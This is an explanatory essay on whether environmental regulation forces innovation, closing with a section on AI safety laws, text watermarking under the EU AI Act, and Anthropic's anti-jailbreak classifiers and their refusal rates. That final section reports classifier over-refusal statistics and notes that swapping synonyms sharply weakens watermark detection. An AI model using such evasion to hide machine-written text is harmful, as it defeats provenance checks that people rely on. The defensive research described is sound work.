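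Pollution spending is an imperfect measure of how strict regulation is because it depends partly on innovation. An industry that invents a cheap way to comply reports low spending, so it looks both inventive and lightly regulated, which would make the estimated effect of regulation on innovation too small. The spending figures also combine every type of rule, from requirements to install standard equipment to limits that no existing technology could meet, so neither study can isolate the effect of technology forcing.

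Ambec and colleagues cite work by Nick Johnstone and others, based on a World Economic Forum survey, which found that a policy's stability and flexibility each had an effect on innovation beyond that of its strictness. The result for stability is what one would expect from the commitment problem.

### Sulphur scrubbers

*Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) uses patents, public research budgets, interviews and learning curves to trace improvements in scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas. In a companion article, Taylor and colleagues conclude that regulation did more to induce invention than government research spending did, and that the strictness of the rules influenced which technical approach engineers pursued.

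A learning curve, the plot of cost against cumulative production mentioned earlier, usually has the form

*cost = aX^(−b)*

where *X* is the total amount that industry has built or operated so far. If *b* is 0.25, for example, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 16%. But a learning curve can't show that experience caused the whole reduction, because time also passes while experience accumulates, and materials, electronics and scientific knowledge improve with it.

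Other estimates of technical progress in scrubbers differ. Popp cites a 1998 study by Allen Bellas that found no significant progress among scrubbers installed by 1992. He also cites Curtis Carlson and others, who attributed to new technology about 20% of the fall between 1985 and 1995 in the cost of removing an extra ton. Both studies used the passage of time to represent technology, which assumes steady progress. Popp used patents instead because inventive activity had risen and fallen.

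His study also compares two types of policy. The 1977 law required most new coal plants to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their flue gas, or 70% if their remaining emissions were very low. In 1990, Congress repealed this requirement and created a market in emission permits, which began operating in 1995. A plant that removed 95% gained nothing extra under the earlier rule, but under the market it could sell the permits it no longer needed.

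Popp had data on 180 scrubbers. Those installed under the two laws performed very differently:

| Share of sulphur dioxide removed | Scrubbers under the 1977 law | Scrubbers from 1990 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 90% | 39% | 4% |
| Exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| Between 90% and 95% | 0% | 12% |
| 95% or more | 17% | 73% |

A scrubber that removes 95% lets out half as much as one that removes 90%, so the difference is larger than it looks.

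To find out whether inventions caused it, Popp built a measure of the knowledge available when each scrubber was installed. He gave a patent that was *s* years old the weight

*e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))*

A patent's weight rises as the idea spreads and falls as the patent becomes obsolete, so its influence is greatest after four years. Patents granted before 1990 had almost no effect on the share of sulphur dioxide that scrubbers removed. A patent from the 1990s raised that share by about 0.024 percentage points after four years, so a typical year's 66 patents raised it by about 1.6 points.

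Four years after it was granted, an average older patent cut the yearly cost of running a scrubber by about $4,100, compared with an average bill of $3.05 million (in 1982 dollars). Popp calculates that the savings from one such patent would be worth about $6 million to the industry over 30 years, roughly four times the average research spending behind an American patent. Patents from the 1990s saved somewhat more per scrubber.

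Firms under the fixed standard therefore looked for cheaper ways to reach 90%, while firms under the permit market also looked for cleaner methods. The market did not increase invention overall. Patenting on sulphur dioxide control had peaked long before trading began, and it did not recover partly because power companies no longer had to use scrubbers. More than half of the cuts in 1995 came from other methods, mainly low-sulphur coal. Forecasters had expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a ton at first, but the price fell to around $100, which made a better scrubber less valuable.

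This comparison has several limits. Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the 1990s, and some of those were in service before trading began. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90%, so the market price was not their only incentive. And companies that chose a scrubber when they could have switched coal may have had the most to gain from an efficient model.

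Studies of other countries find a similar link between rules and patents. A paper Hounshell co-wrote on nitrogen oxide controls for power plants reports that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States began only once each country had strict rules. The costs of building and running the equipment fell with later generations. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, adds that inventors in countries that regulated late still patented technologies that others had already worked on. American patents often built on the earlier foreign ones. Some of the patents that follow a rule therefore probably cover useful adaptations of known equipment to local conditions rather than new technologies.

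### Substitutes for CFCs

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to end it. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) compared research on 14 possible substitutes with research on a control group of industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with the ozone layer. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the chemicals' names, and used software that sorts documents by the words they contain to adjust for differences in what each chemical was used for.

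Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in patents on the control chemicals after 1987 from the change in patents on the substitutes. This removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general increase in chemical research. She estimated that the agreement increased patents on substitutes by 400% and articles by 500%. She also used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of control chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' history before 1987, which gave increases of only about 135% and 180%. Both methods show a large effect, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

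The agreement may have had less influence if industry already had substitutes. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The site says the existence of substitutes made regulation possible. Dugoua agrees that chemists had long known of the substitutes, but manufacturers stopped research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no sign of regulation. They still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, learn to produce them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them.

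She also considers whether firms had done this work in secret and filed their patents once the agreement was signed. That would have produced a sudden jump in 1987 or 1988, but patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Consumer pressure is another possible cause, but patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered.

These findings don't rule out DuPont's influence on the agreement. Dugoua describes the first targets as modest and close to what industry thought it could achieve with enough research. Early knowledge of substitutes probably made the agreement easier to sign. The agreement then gave firms a reason to develop those substitutes, which made the later ban easier to accept.

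Dugoua's counts may exaggerate the amount of new research, because they include any patent that names a substitute. Once HFC-134a was an ordinary refrigerant, the inventor of a new compressor might mention it without having done any research on it. Dugoua got similar results when she gave more weight to patents that named a substitute more often, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

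The published version of her paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), again concludes that the protocol increased both science and innovation. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase them down too. Roger (2025), in *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation*, measured the effect of that agreement using the fees that owners pay to keep patents in force. Owners let a patent lapse if they expect it to earn less than the fee, so renewals can be used to estimate what they think their patents are worth. Roger estimates average gains of up to €40,000 for each cohort of patents and finds no losses. These are private gains in the value of inventions that already existed, so they are not evidence that the amendment produced new ones.

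### Whether the research is additional

These studies do not show how much pollution research displaces other work. Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether carmakers' work on emissions displaced other projects. Popp asks whether the research that made scrubbers cheaper would have been more productive elsewhere, although his estimate of its value suggests it paid for itself.

Jaffe and Palmer found an increase in an industry's total research spending, which is some evidence that pollution research did not only replace other projects. But part of the increase may have gone into higher pay, and one industry may have hired its researchers from another. Evidence on investment is less favourable. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of American paper mills by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian, in which stricter rules tended to divert investment from productivity to pollution control.

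Displacement would also distort a comparison like Dugoua's. If chemists moved from the control chemicals to the substitutes, research on the control chemicals would fall and the agreement's effect would look too large. She found that 75% of the organisations with patents on substitutes had never patented anything on the control chemicals, so few could have moved staff directly between the two. The figure doesn't cover research the same companies might have done on other products, such as drugs or plastics.

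Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the European Union's carbon market, a price policy that covers only industrial sites above certain sizes, so they could compare regulated firms with similar firms whose sites were too small to be covered. The market increased regulated firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%, with no sign that it reduced their other patenting. Because these firms held a small share of low-carbon patents, the market raised Europe's total by less than 1%.

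Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) examined car patents in 80 countries, using differences in fuel prices, including tax. A 10% higher price was associated with roughly 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. In this case one kind of research displaced another, which is largely what a government would want from a fuel tax. Firms with a history of engine research also tended to continue with it, as the model of directed technical change described earlier predicts. The effect of a fuel tax alone may differ from these estimates, because fuel prices change for many other reasons and drivers may respond differently to a tax they expect to last.

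None of these studies measures what society lost when a researcher changed projects. It is reassuring that other patents did not fall, but patents would not show whether a firm had postponed routine improvements to an existing product.

### Standards compared with prices

The evidence that rules redirect invention is strong because it comes from several methods. Patents rose around the two most demanding American exhaust laws and after strict power-plant rules in three countries. They also rose much faster for CFC substitutes than for comparable chemicals. Each study has a plausible alternative explanation, but no single alternative fits all of them. The patents that followed California's electric-car mandate fit the same pattern. The size of the effect is much less certain. More patents do not necessarily make compliance cheaper, and only the scrubber research connects inventions to operating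 costs.

These estimates can't settle whether a technology-forcing standard induces more innovation than a price, because the policies differed in stringency. The Montreal Protocol, which was followed by an increase of 135% or more, led to a ban. The 10% increase came from the European carbon market, where firms could go on emitting if they held permits, which were cheap for much of the period studied. A carbon price high enough to end the use of coal might have had an effect as large as the protocol's.

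Popp's study comes closest to a fair test because it follows one technology under both types of policy. Permits did more to direct invention toward cleaner scrubbers, but neither policy clearly led to more invention overall. However, the standard in the study required only 90% removal, which scrubber makers could already provide, and gave no reward for removing more. A technology-forcing standard of 98% might also have led to cleaner scrubbers, or power companies might have asked Congress for a delay. To separate the effects of the two policies, a researcher would need a forcing standard and an equally strict price applied to similar firms at the same time, and none of these studies had such a case.

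## The Porter hypothesis and productivity

A firm that invents a cheaper way to comply with a rule may still be worse off than it would be without the rule. But Michael Porter, who teaches business strategy at Harvard, argued in a short 1991 essay for *Scientific American*, "America's Green Strategy", that strict environmental rules often help firms to compete. According to Resources' *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, the conventional view was that tighter American standards would raise costs and send jobs and pollution to countries with laxer ones. Ambec and colleagues trace the idea that pollution control can reduce waste back to the 1800s, but credit Porter with bringing it into mainstream debate.

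### Pollution as waste

Porter and van der Linde (1995) set out the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. Pollution is usually material or energy that a firm has bought and failed to turn into a product. The firm then pays again to handle, store and dispose of it, so cutting pollution should often cut costs.

In this account, firms miss these savings because managers have limited attention and poor information. One large chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. In the EPA's Green Lights programme, companies that volunteered to examine their electricity use received advice on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining.

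A rule can draw managers' attention to waste and put pressure on them to reduce it. It also makes investment in cleaner production more certain to pay off, and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing. Porter and van der Linde write that requiring companies to report their releases often leads to improvement, even without a limit on those releases. One such requirement, in a 1986 American law, made more than 20,000 factories report their releases of about 320 toxic chemicals.

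Porter and van der Linde call the savings from innovation prompted by regulation "innovation offsets". Some inventions only make waste cheaper to treat, which lowers the cost of complying. Others also improve the product or the way the firm makes it, and only these can leave the firm better off than before the rule. Porter and van der Linde expect strict rules to produce more of the second kind, because a firm can meet a lax limit by adding a filter but may have to redesign its process to meet a strict one. They suggest that savings could grow faster than costs as a limit tightens, which would reduce the net cost, but they do not measure this effect.

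Most of their evidence comes from individual companies. Raytheon had to stop using CFCs to clean circuit boards, and its scientists at first thought it impossible to eliminate them completely. The company adopted a reusable cleaner that raised average product quality and cost less to use. Hitachi redesigned its appliances after Japan passed a recycling law in 1991, and the redesign cut the number of parts in a washing machine by 16%.

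For four projects, Porter and van der Linde give enough figures to work out how long the investment took to pay for itself:

| Company and change | Investment | Yearly saving or revenue | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical, new way of scrubbing acid gas | $250,000 | $2.4 million | About 5 weeks |
| Robbins, closed water system for plating jewellery | $220,000 | $115,000 | 1.9 years |
| Rhône-Poulenc, recovery of by-products for sale | 76 million francs | 20.1 million francs | 3.8 years |
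| 3M, water-based coating for tablets | $60,000 | $15,000 | 4 years |

The 3M project also spared the company $180,000 of pollution control equipment, so it was clearly worth doing under the rule. Without the rule, 3M would not have needed that equipment, and a sensible manager might have declined to spend $60,000 to save $15,000 a year. The project therefore made compliance cheaper, but it is weak evidence that the rule made 3M richer. If the figures are right, Dow's project would have been worth doing under any rules.

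The broadest evidence they cite is a study of 29 American chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research group. Of 181 steps the plants had taken to produce less waste, only one raised costs overall. Where the researchers could calculate it, each dollar spent saved an average of $3.49 a year. But the plants had chosen these steps, presumably because they looked worthwhile. The study does not give the cost of the plants' other compliance measures, and the plants named waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation.

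### Which rules are supposed to pay

Porter and van der Linde do not claim that every strict rule benefits firms. They want regulators to leave the method to industry, reward continuous improvement, and minimize uncertainty. They therefore prefer taxes and tradable permits even to performance standards. They also want agencies to involve industry from the start and to promise to keep a standard in place for perhaps five years. They think a country's rules should be slightly stricter than its trading partners', but not so different that its firms develop products nobody else will need.

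These conditions make the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can blame any bad result on a badly designed rule. Porter and van der Linde do this when they say that studies of existing American laws cannot measure what better laws would achieve.

They also point to industry's record of false alarms. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president at Ford, warned that the 1970 Clean Air Act would halt American car production after 1 January 1975. Production continued, but the EPA had suspended the original limits, so the industry did not have to meet them that year.

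### The economists' reply

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. Their starting point was the ordinary economic view of the firm. Write *M* for all the production methods open to a firm and *R* for those that a rule still allows. Since every method in *R* is also in *M*,

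*highest profit in R ≤ highest profit in M*

A rule can leave a firm's profit unchanged or reduce it, but cannot raise it, because the firm would already be using a cleaner method if it were more profitable. Economists illustrate this with a joke that a $10 bill on the pavement cannot be real, because somebody would have picked it up.

Palmer and her co-authors also objected to the case histories. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they noted that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, it would be hard not to find some that had gained. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their companies, despite any savings on particular projects. The Commerce Department estimated national spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102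 billion and the offsetting savings at less than $2 billion.

The official figure for savings may well be too low, since a firm might not record better product quality as a benefit of pollution control. But the gap would close only if the statisticians had missed $50 of savings for every dollar they counted.

Both sides' evidence may be sound. The economist David Popp suggested in 2005 that returns to research are very uneven, so a few inventions repay the whole cost of a rule but the average one does not. Researchers who collect striking cases will therefore find inventions that repay the cost, while those who study a whole economy will find that the average invention does not.

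### Three versions of the claim

In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer separated three claims that people were making under Porter's name:

- **Weak version.** Environmental regulation leads firms to innovate.
- **Narrow version.** Flexible rules, such as taxes or performance standards, do this better than design standards.
- **Strong version.** The innovation often more than repays the cost of complying.

The weak version is hardly controversial, and the patent studies support it. It follows from the older idea of induced innovation and leaves open whether the firm gains. Economists have argued mainly about the strong version.

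### When the strong version could hold

The economists' inequality assumes that the firm knows its options, that the people in charge want profit, and that rivals, customers and suppliers behave the same way with or without the rule. Ambec and colleagues review models that drop one or another of these assumptions. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation requires.

**Managers' biases.** Suppose a project costs $100 now and brings later savings worth $150 to the firm's owners. A manager who gives later savings only 60% of their value counts them as $90, so he keeps putting the project off. A rule that makes him do it leaves the owners $50 better off. For a project that costs *F* and saves *S*, and a manager who counts only a share *β* of later savings, this requires

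*βS < F < S*

The net saving, *S − F*, must also exceed the rule's other costs. If the firm has to buy a $70 filter as well, it ends up $20 worse off. In another model, managers tell their company that new technology costs more than it does and keep part of the difference. A rule can reduce how much they keep, and the firm gains if that reduction is larger than the cost of compliance.

Regulation can raise profits when firms benefit from each other's research. Two rivals can each spend $100 on research into a process that is both cleaner and more productive. Each project is worth $80 to the firm that does it and another $80 to the rival, which copies it. A firm that does the research alone loses $20, so neither starts. If a rule makes both do it, each gains $160 and ends up $60 ahead. This result requires that research cost more than a firm gains from its own project but less than it gains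 from all the firms' projects together. A research subsidy could have the same effect without any limit on pollution.

**A first-mover advantage.** Firms in a country that regulates early pay a cost *C* to adapt. If other countries later adopt similar rules, with probability *p*, the early firms earn extra export profits *G*. They gain on average if *pG > C*. For example, if adapting costs $100 million and the possible profits are $300 million, *p* must be above one in three. Porter and van der Linde cite Scandinavian makers of pulp-bleaching equipment as a success. As a counterexample, they cite the American law on abandoned toxic waste sites, which gives American cleanup firms little to export unless other countries require the same work. The Scandinavian gains went to the equipment makers, though, and the pulp mills that had to buy the equipment may still have lost. Some of an early mover's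 profit also comes at the expense of foreign rivals, so not every country can gain this way.

A rule can benefit a factory by drawing new equipment suppliers into the market. For example, a device would save a factory $50 in materials, but nobody buys it because its only maker charges $90. A rule creates a large market for the device, other makers enter, and competition lowers the price to $40. The factory is now $10 better off than it was without the rule. It gains only because the $50 saving is less than the old price and more than the new one. Ambec and Barla add that even a best-available-technology standard may lead equipment makers to compete to have the best device. But if the device only reduces pollution and saves no materials, the factory still pays $40 for something it would not otherwise have bought.

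All four explanations therefore depend on savings or sales that the rule makes possible. None of them implies that a purely protective device will be profitable for the firm that has to install it, unless the firm can sell others what it has learned.

### What happened to productivity

Economists usually test the strong version by measuring total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted total of labour, machinery and materials. If a factory makes 100 units of output from 100 units of inputs and then installs a filter that adds 3 units of input, its productivity falls by about 3%, because cleaner air does not count as output. Productivity rises only if the firm saves more than 3 units elsewhere.

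Early studies mostly found that regulation hurt productivity. Ambec and colleagues cite Frank Gollop and Mark Roberts, who estimated in 1983 that sulphur dioxide rules had slowed the productivity growth of American power companies by 43% in the 1970s.

The best-known result in Porter's favour comes from oil refineries. Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) compared refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the country's strictest air pollution rules, with those elsewhere. They measured inputs and output in physical quantities, so fuel price changes could not distort the comparison. Each new local rule cost a refinery about $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet productivity at the Los Angeles refineries rose sharply from 1987 to 1992 while it fell in other regions. The refineries may have modernised their plants while installing pollution equipment,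 which is the kind of redesign Porter described. But the study covers a small group of plants in one city, and local conditions could have helped them in other ways. Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian found the opposite for American paper mills between 1979 and 1990.

Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) had far more data, with nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that fail a national air quality standard for a pollutant must regulate local emitters of it more strictly. The economists could therefore compare polluting plants in failing counties with similar plants in other counties, and with clean plants, which faced no such rules in any county.

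Greenstone, List and Syverson found that stricter regulation lowered productivity by about 2.6% at polluting plants that stayed open. The loss rose to 4.8% when they accounted for plants that had closed and for price increases that made output look larger than it was. That amounts to about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits in the period. Carbon monoxide rules, however, were associated with higher productivity, especially at refineries, which makes it more likely that Berman and Bui's result reflects something about that industry rather than chance.

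This study is the strongest single piece of evidence against the strong version of the Porter hypothesis as a general claim. But if strict rules in one county led a supplier to invent something that plants everywhere then bought, productivity would rise in both groups and the comparison would miss the benefit. The rules also mostly required equipment that was already available, so the study is a better guide to the cost of ordinary regulation than of technology forcing.

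Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) used an OECD survey of more than 4,000 facilities in seven industrialised countries to study how regulation affects innovation and, in turn, profit. They first estimated how much extra environmental innovation accompanied stricter rules, then tested whether that innovation improved business performance. It did, but the rules also reduced performance directly, by more than the innovation restored. The data are managers' own reports, including their views of how strict the rules were, so a manager of a struggling plant might have blamed regulation.

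Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since a firm buys equipment at once but may need years to redesign a process. In an earlier study of 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, Lanoie and others found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. By the fourth year, the gains more than offset the initial loss. Studies that compare regulation and productivity in the same year would show only the loss.

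### Comparing countries

The OECD built an index of how strict each member country's environmental policy is, which made wider comparisons possible. OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* applies it to ten manufacturing industries in 17 countries from 1990 to 2009. The estimated effect of tighter policy on an industry's productivity growth is proportional to

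*0.12 − 0.15 × gap*

where *gap* is the industry's distance from the world's most productive. Industries at the frontier gain, and the gain disappears at a gap of 0.8.

Data on individual firms from 11 of the countries are less favourable. Only about a fifth of firms, the most productive ones, gained from tighter policy, while the least productive half lost. The most likely explanation for the difference is that weak firms closed. If one of two equally large firms has a productivity of 100 and the other 60, the average is 80. When the second closes, the average rises to 100, even though the first is no more productive than before. A rise in an industry's productivity is therefore not enough to support Porter's claim about firms. The index also leaves out enforcement, which matters a great deal for the rules in the earlier case histories.

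De Santis, Esposito and Jona Lasinio (2020), in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth*, found small productivity gains for 14 countries between 1990 and 2013. They used two measures, one of which counts reduced pollution as output. With the ordinary measure, the estimated effect on output per hour was about 40% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The adjusted measure may be the better guide to whether a policy benefits society, but the strong version of the hypothesis concerns firms, which earn no revenue from cleaner air.

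The two studies also differ on the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis. The OECD found that taxes and permits had a better effect on productivity than other rules, while De Santis and colleagues found that both kinds raised productivity.

Reviews of the literature are inconclusive. Koźluk and Zipperer (2014), in *Environmental Policies and Productivity Growth*, judged many of the studies fragile and too dependent on their setting to support general conclusions. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive results were more likely for regions and countries than for firms or plants, as one would expect if part of the gain comes from weak firms closing or equipment makers growing.

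More recent studies suggest that some policies cause only small losses, though they don't support the strong version of the hypothesis. Nicola Benatti and colleagues (2024) followed firms in the euro area for five years after each change in policy. Tighter rules reduced productivity growth more at heavy polluters than at cleaner firms, though large polluters lost less than small ones. Support for new technology did better than other policies. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied French manufacturers in the European carbon market and found that it cut their emissions by 14–16% without any detectable fall in their economic activity. The firms received many of their permits free, which kept the cost down. Even so, the result suggests that firms can sometimes cut pollution substantially at little cost, a more modest claim than Porter's.

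### Why technology forcing does not need the strong version

Suppose a new limit costs a carmaker $300 per car at first. After ten years of research and production, the device needed to comply costs $100 and saves $40 on other parts, so the net cost is $60. This 80% drop would be a great success for technology forcing. The strong version of the Porter hypothesis is still false in this case, because the carmaker would be $60 better off per car without the rule.

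Technology forcing requires the net cost of compliance to fall well below its level when the government adopts the standard, and the strong Porter hypothesis requires it to fall below zero. The vinyl chloride limit met the first condition, since it cost industry far less than forecast, but nobody has shown that the gas the plants recovered was worth what they had spent.

The productivity studies therefore provide little evidence about whether technology forcing works. Compliance costs could have fallen steeply from a higher starting point and still left a 4.8% loss, and Greenstone and his co-authors did not set out to measure how those costs changed over time. A rule can also be justified even if firms lose by it. If the pollution from each car does $500 of harm to other people, a limit that costs the maker $60 per car is worth having. Palmer and her co-authors wanted governments to judge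 rules this way, by comparing the full cost with the benefit to society, rather than promise that the cost would disappear.

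## AI safety rules and their effects so far

As of late 2026, most AI safety laws set no numerical limit comparable to the US car emissions standard of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. They require developers to explain how they will manage the risks of their models, but largely let them decide what level of risk is acceptable. The best-documented attempt to force new safety technology is a policy that the developer Anthropic wrote for itself in 2023.

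### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest AI models. The biggest of these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

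Laws that enforce a company's own safety plan may discourage ambitious plans. A developer that promises a safeguard it has not yet invented risks a fine if the research fails, and it can comply more easily by promising little. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of a revision to its voluntary policy mentions a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company publishes to meet such laws.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code often calls for outside evaluators. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the EU's AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories in July 2026. Such a clause would let a developer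 consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors had begun to do so. The AI Office said companies could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances and with supporting evidence. Even so, one careless company could loosen the standard for the rest.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned some AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban can cover a general-purpose image tool if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. These safeguards must reflect the state of the art, including output filters and training the model to refuse. This ban comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring a level of safety, but it works much like a best-available-technology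 standard.

| Kind of duty | Main examples | Who decides how safe is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish plans and report incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code for general-purpose models | The developer |
| Accept outside checks | SB 315, parts of the EU code | Mostly the developer, though outsiders check its work |
| Achieve a result | EU bans on certain image generators, EU duty to mark AI-generated content | The law, within the limits of existing technology |

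In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky writes that no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and later led its revision as an Anthropic employee.

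### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act is the most likely exception. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to mark text, images, audio and video from generative AI so that software can identify them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can attach a signed label to an image file, but plain text has no place for one, so they hide a watermark in the wording.

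A language model usually has several plausible next words. The watermark uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

Under the EU AI Act, marks on AI-generated content must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and companies may take cost and the state of the art into account. The US Supreme Court refused to read a similar exception into the Clean Air Act's rules for power plants. The EU's voluntary code on marking is stricter than the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) even if detection is less reliable. They must also make their detection systems work together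 by 2 February 2027. Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

Anthropic has watermarked text worldwide from every Claude model launched since 2 August. It extended the watermark to four older models on 16 November, according to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), though the watermark works only if software developers leave some settings at their defaults. OpenAI switched on its own watermark, textGrain, in November. Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* reports that textGrain covers only users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex in the EU.

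The Act clearly caused OpenAI to adopt its textGrain watermark, since *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to the law. The Act did not cause the basic invention. Google DeepMind published a text watermark in *Nature* in 2024 and was already using it in its Gemini chatbot. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that OpenAI had a working watermark but had not released it, partly because a survey suggested that some users would switch to a rival without one. A rule that binds every company removes that fear, and OpenAI's decision to limit textGrain to the EU fits this explanation.

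The watermark appears to have little effect on customers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT va bientôt ajouter un filigrane invisible à ses réponses* reports that OpenAI found no significant difference in its model's performance with the watermark on. But the watermark is harder to detect in short or edited passages. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, OpenAI found that it caught about 95% of marked 400-token passages in some subject areas, and about 80% of those with 200 tokens. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

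Companies can rely on a weak mark because the Act allows for the limits of existing technology. The code's deadline for compatible detection is closer to technology forcing, because OpenAI's detector recognises only OpenAI's mark. It is too early to say whether companies will meet the deadline.

### Anthropic's rule for itself

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments that required stronger safeguards once a model passed a certain level of capability. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed safeguards that could withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

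Anthropic's policy was technology-forcing in substance because nobody had a reliable defence against jailbreaks in 2023, although Anthropic enforced the policy on itself and could revise it. The obligation had no fixed deadline and would begin when Anthropic's models became capable enough, so faster progress on capabilities left less time to develop the safeguard.

Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan conversations and block those that seem to involve forbidden help with weapons.

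Two pieces of evidence connect this work to the policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers* that they did the research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. They wrote this before the company activated the safeguards, so it is not a later reinterpretation. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

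In his account, the policy mattered at least as much for coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same filters. Many of them had other priorities. A public goal that senior managers supported gave them a common reason to cooperate.

### What the classifiers cost

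An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's chat service, far too much for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a better version that covered only chemical weapons. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

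Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next system, released in January 2026, adds roughly 1% to the computation required and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop in refusals. But that percentage compares two different measures. The earlier 0.38 points was the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic.

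A fairer comparison comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who compared the new system with the previous generation and two intermediate designs:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
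| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Refusals therefore fell by about a third, not 87%. Compute use fell by 96.5%, or about 29-fold, from the previous generation. The 40-fold reduction in the paper's summary is measured against the single classifier, which used 50% more compute than the previous generation.

The roughly 1% figure is consistent with this, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The match is only approximate because the two percentages refer to different Claude models. A classifier that costs the same to run adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

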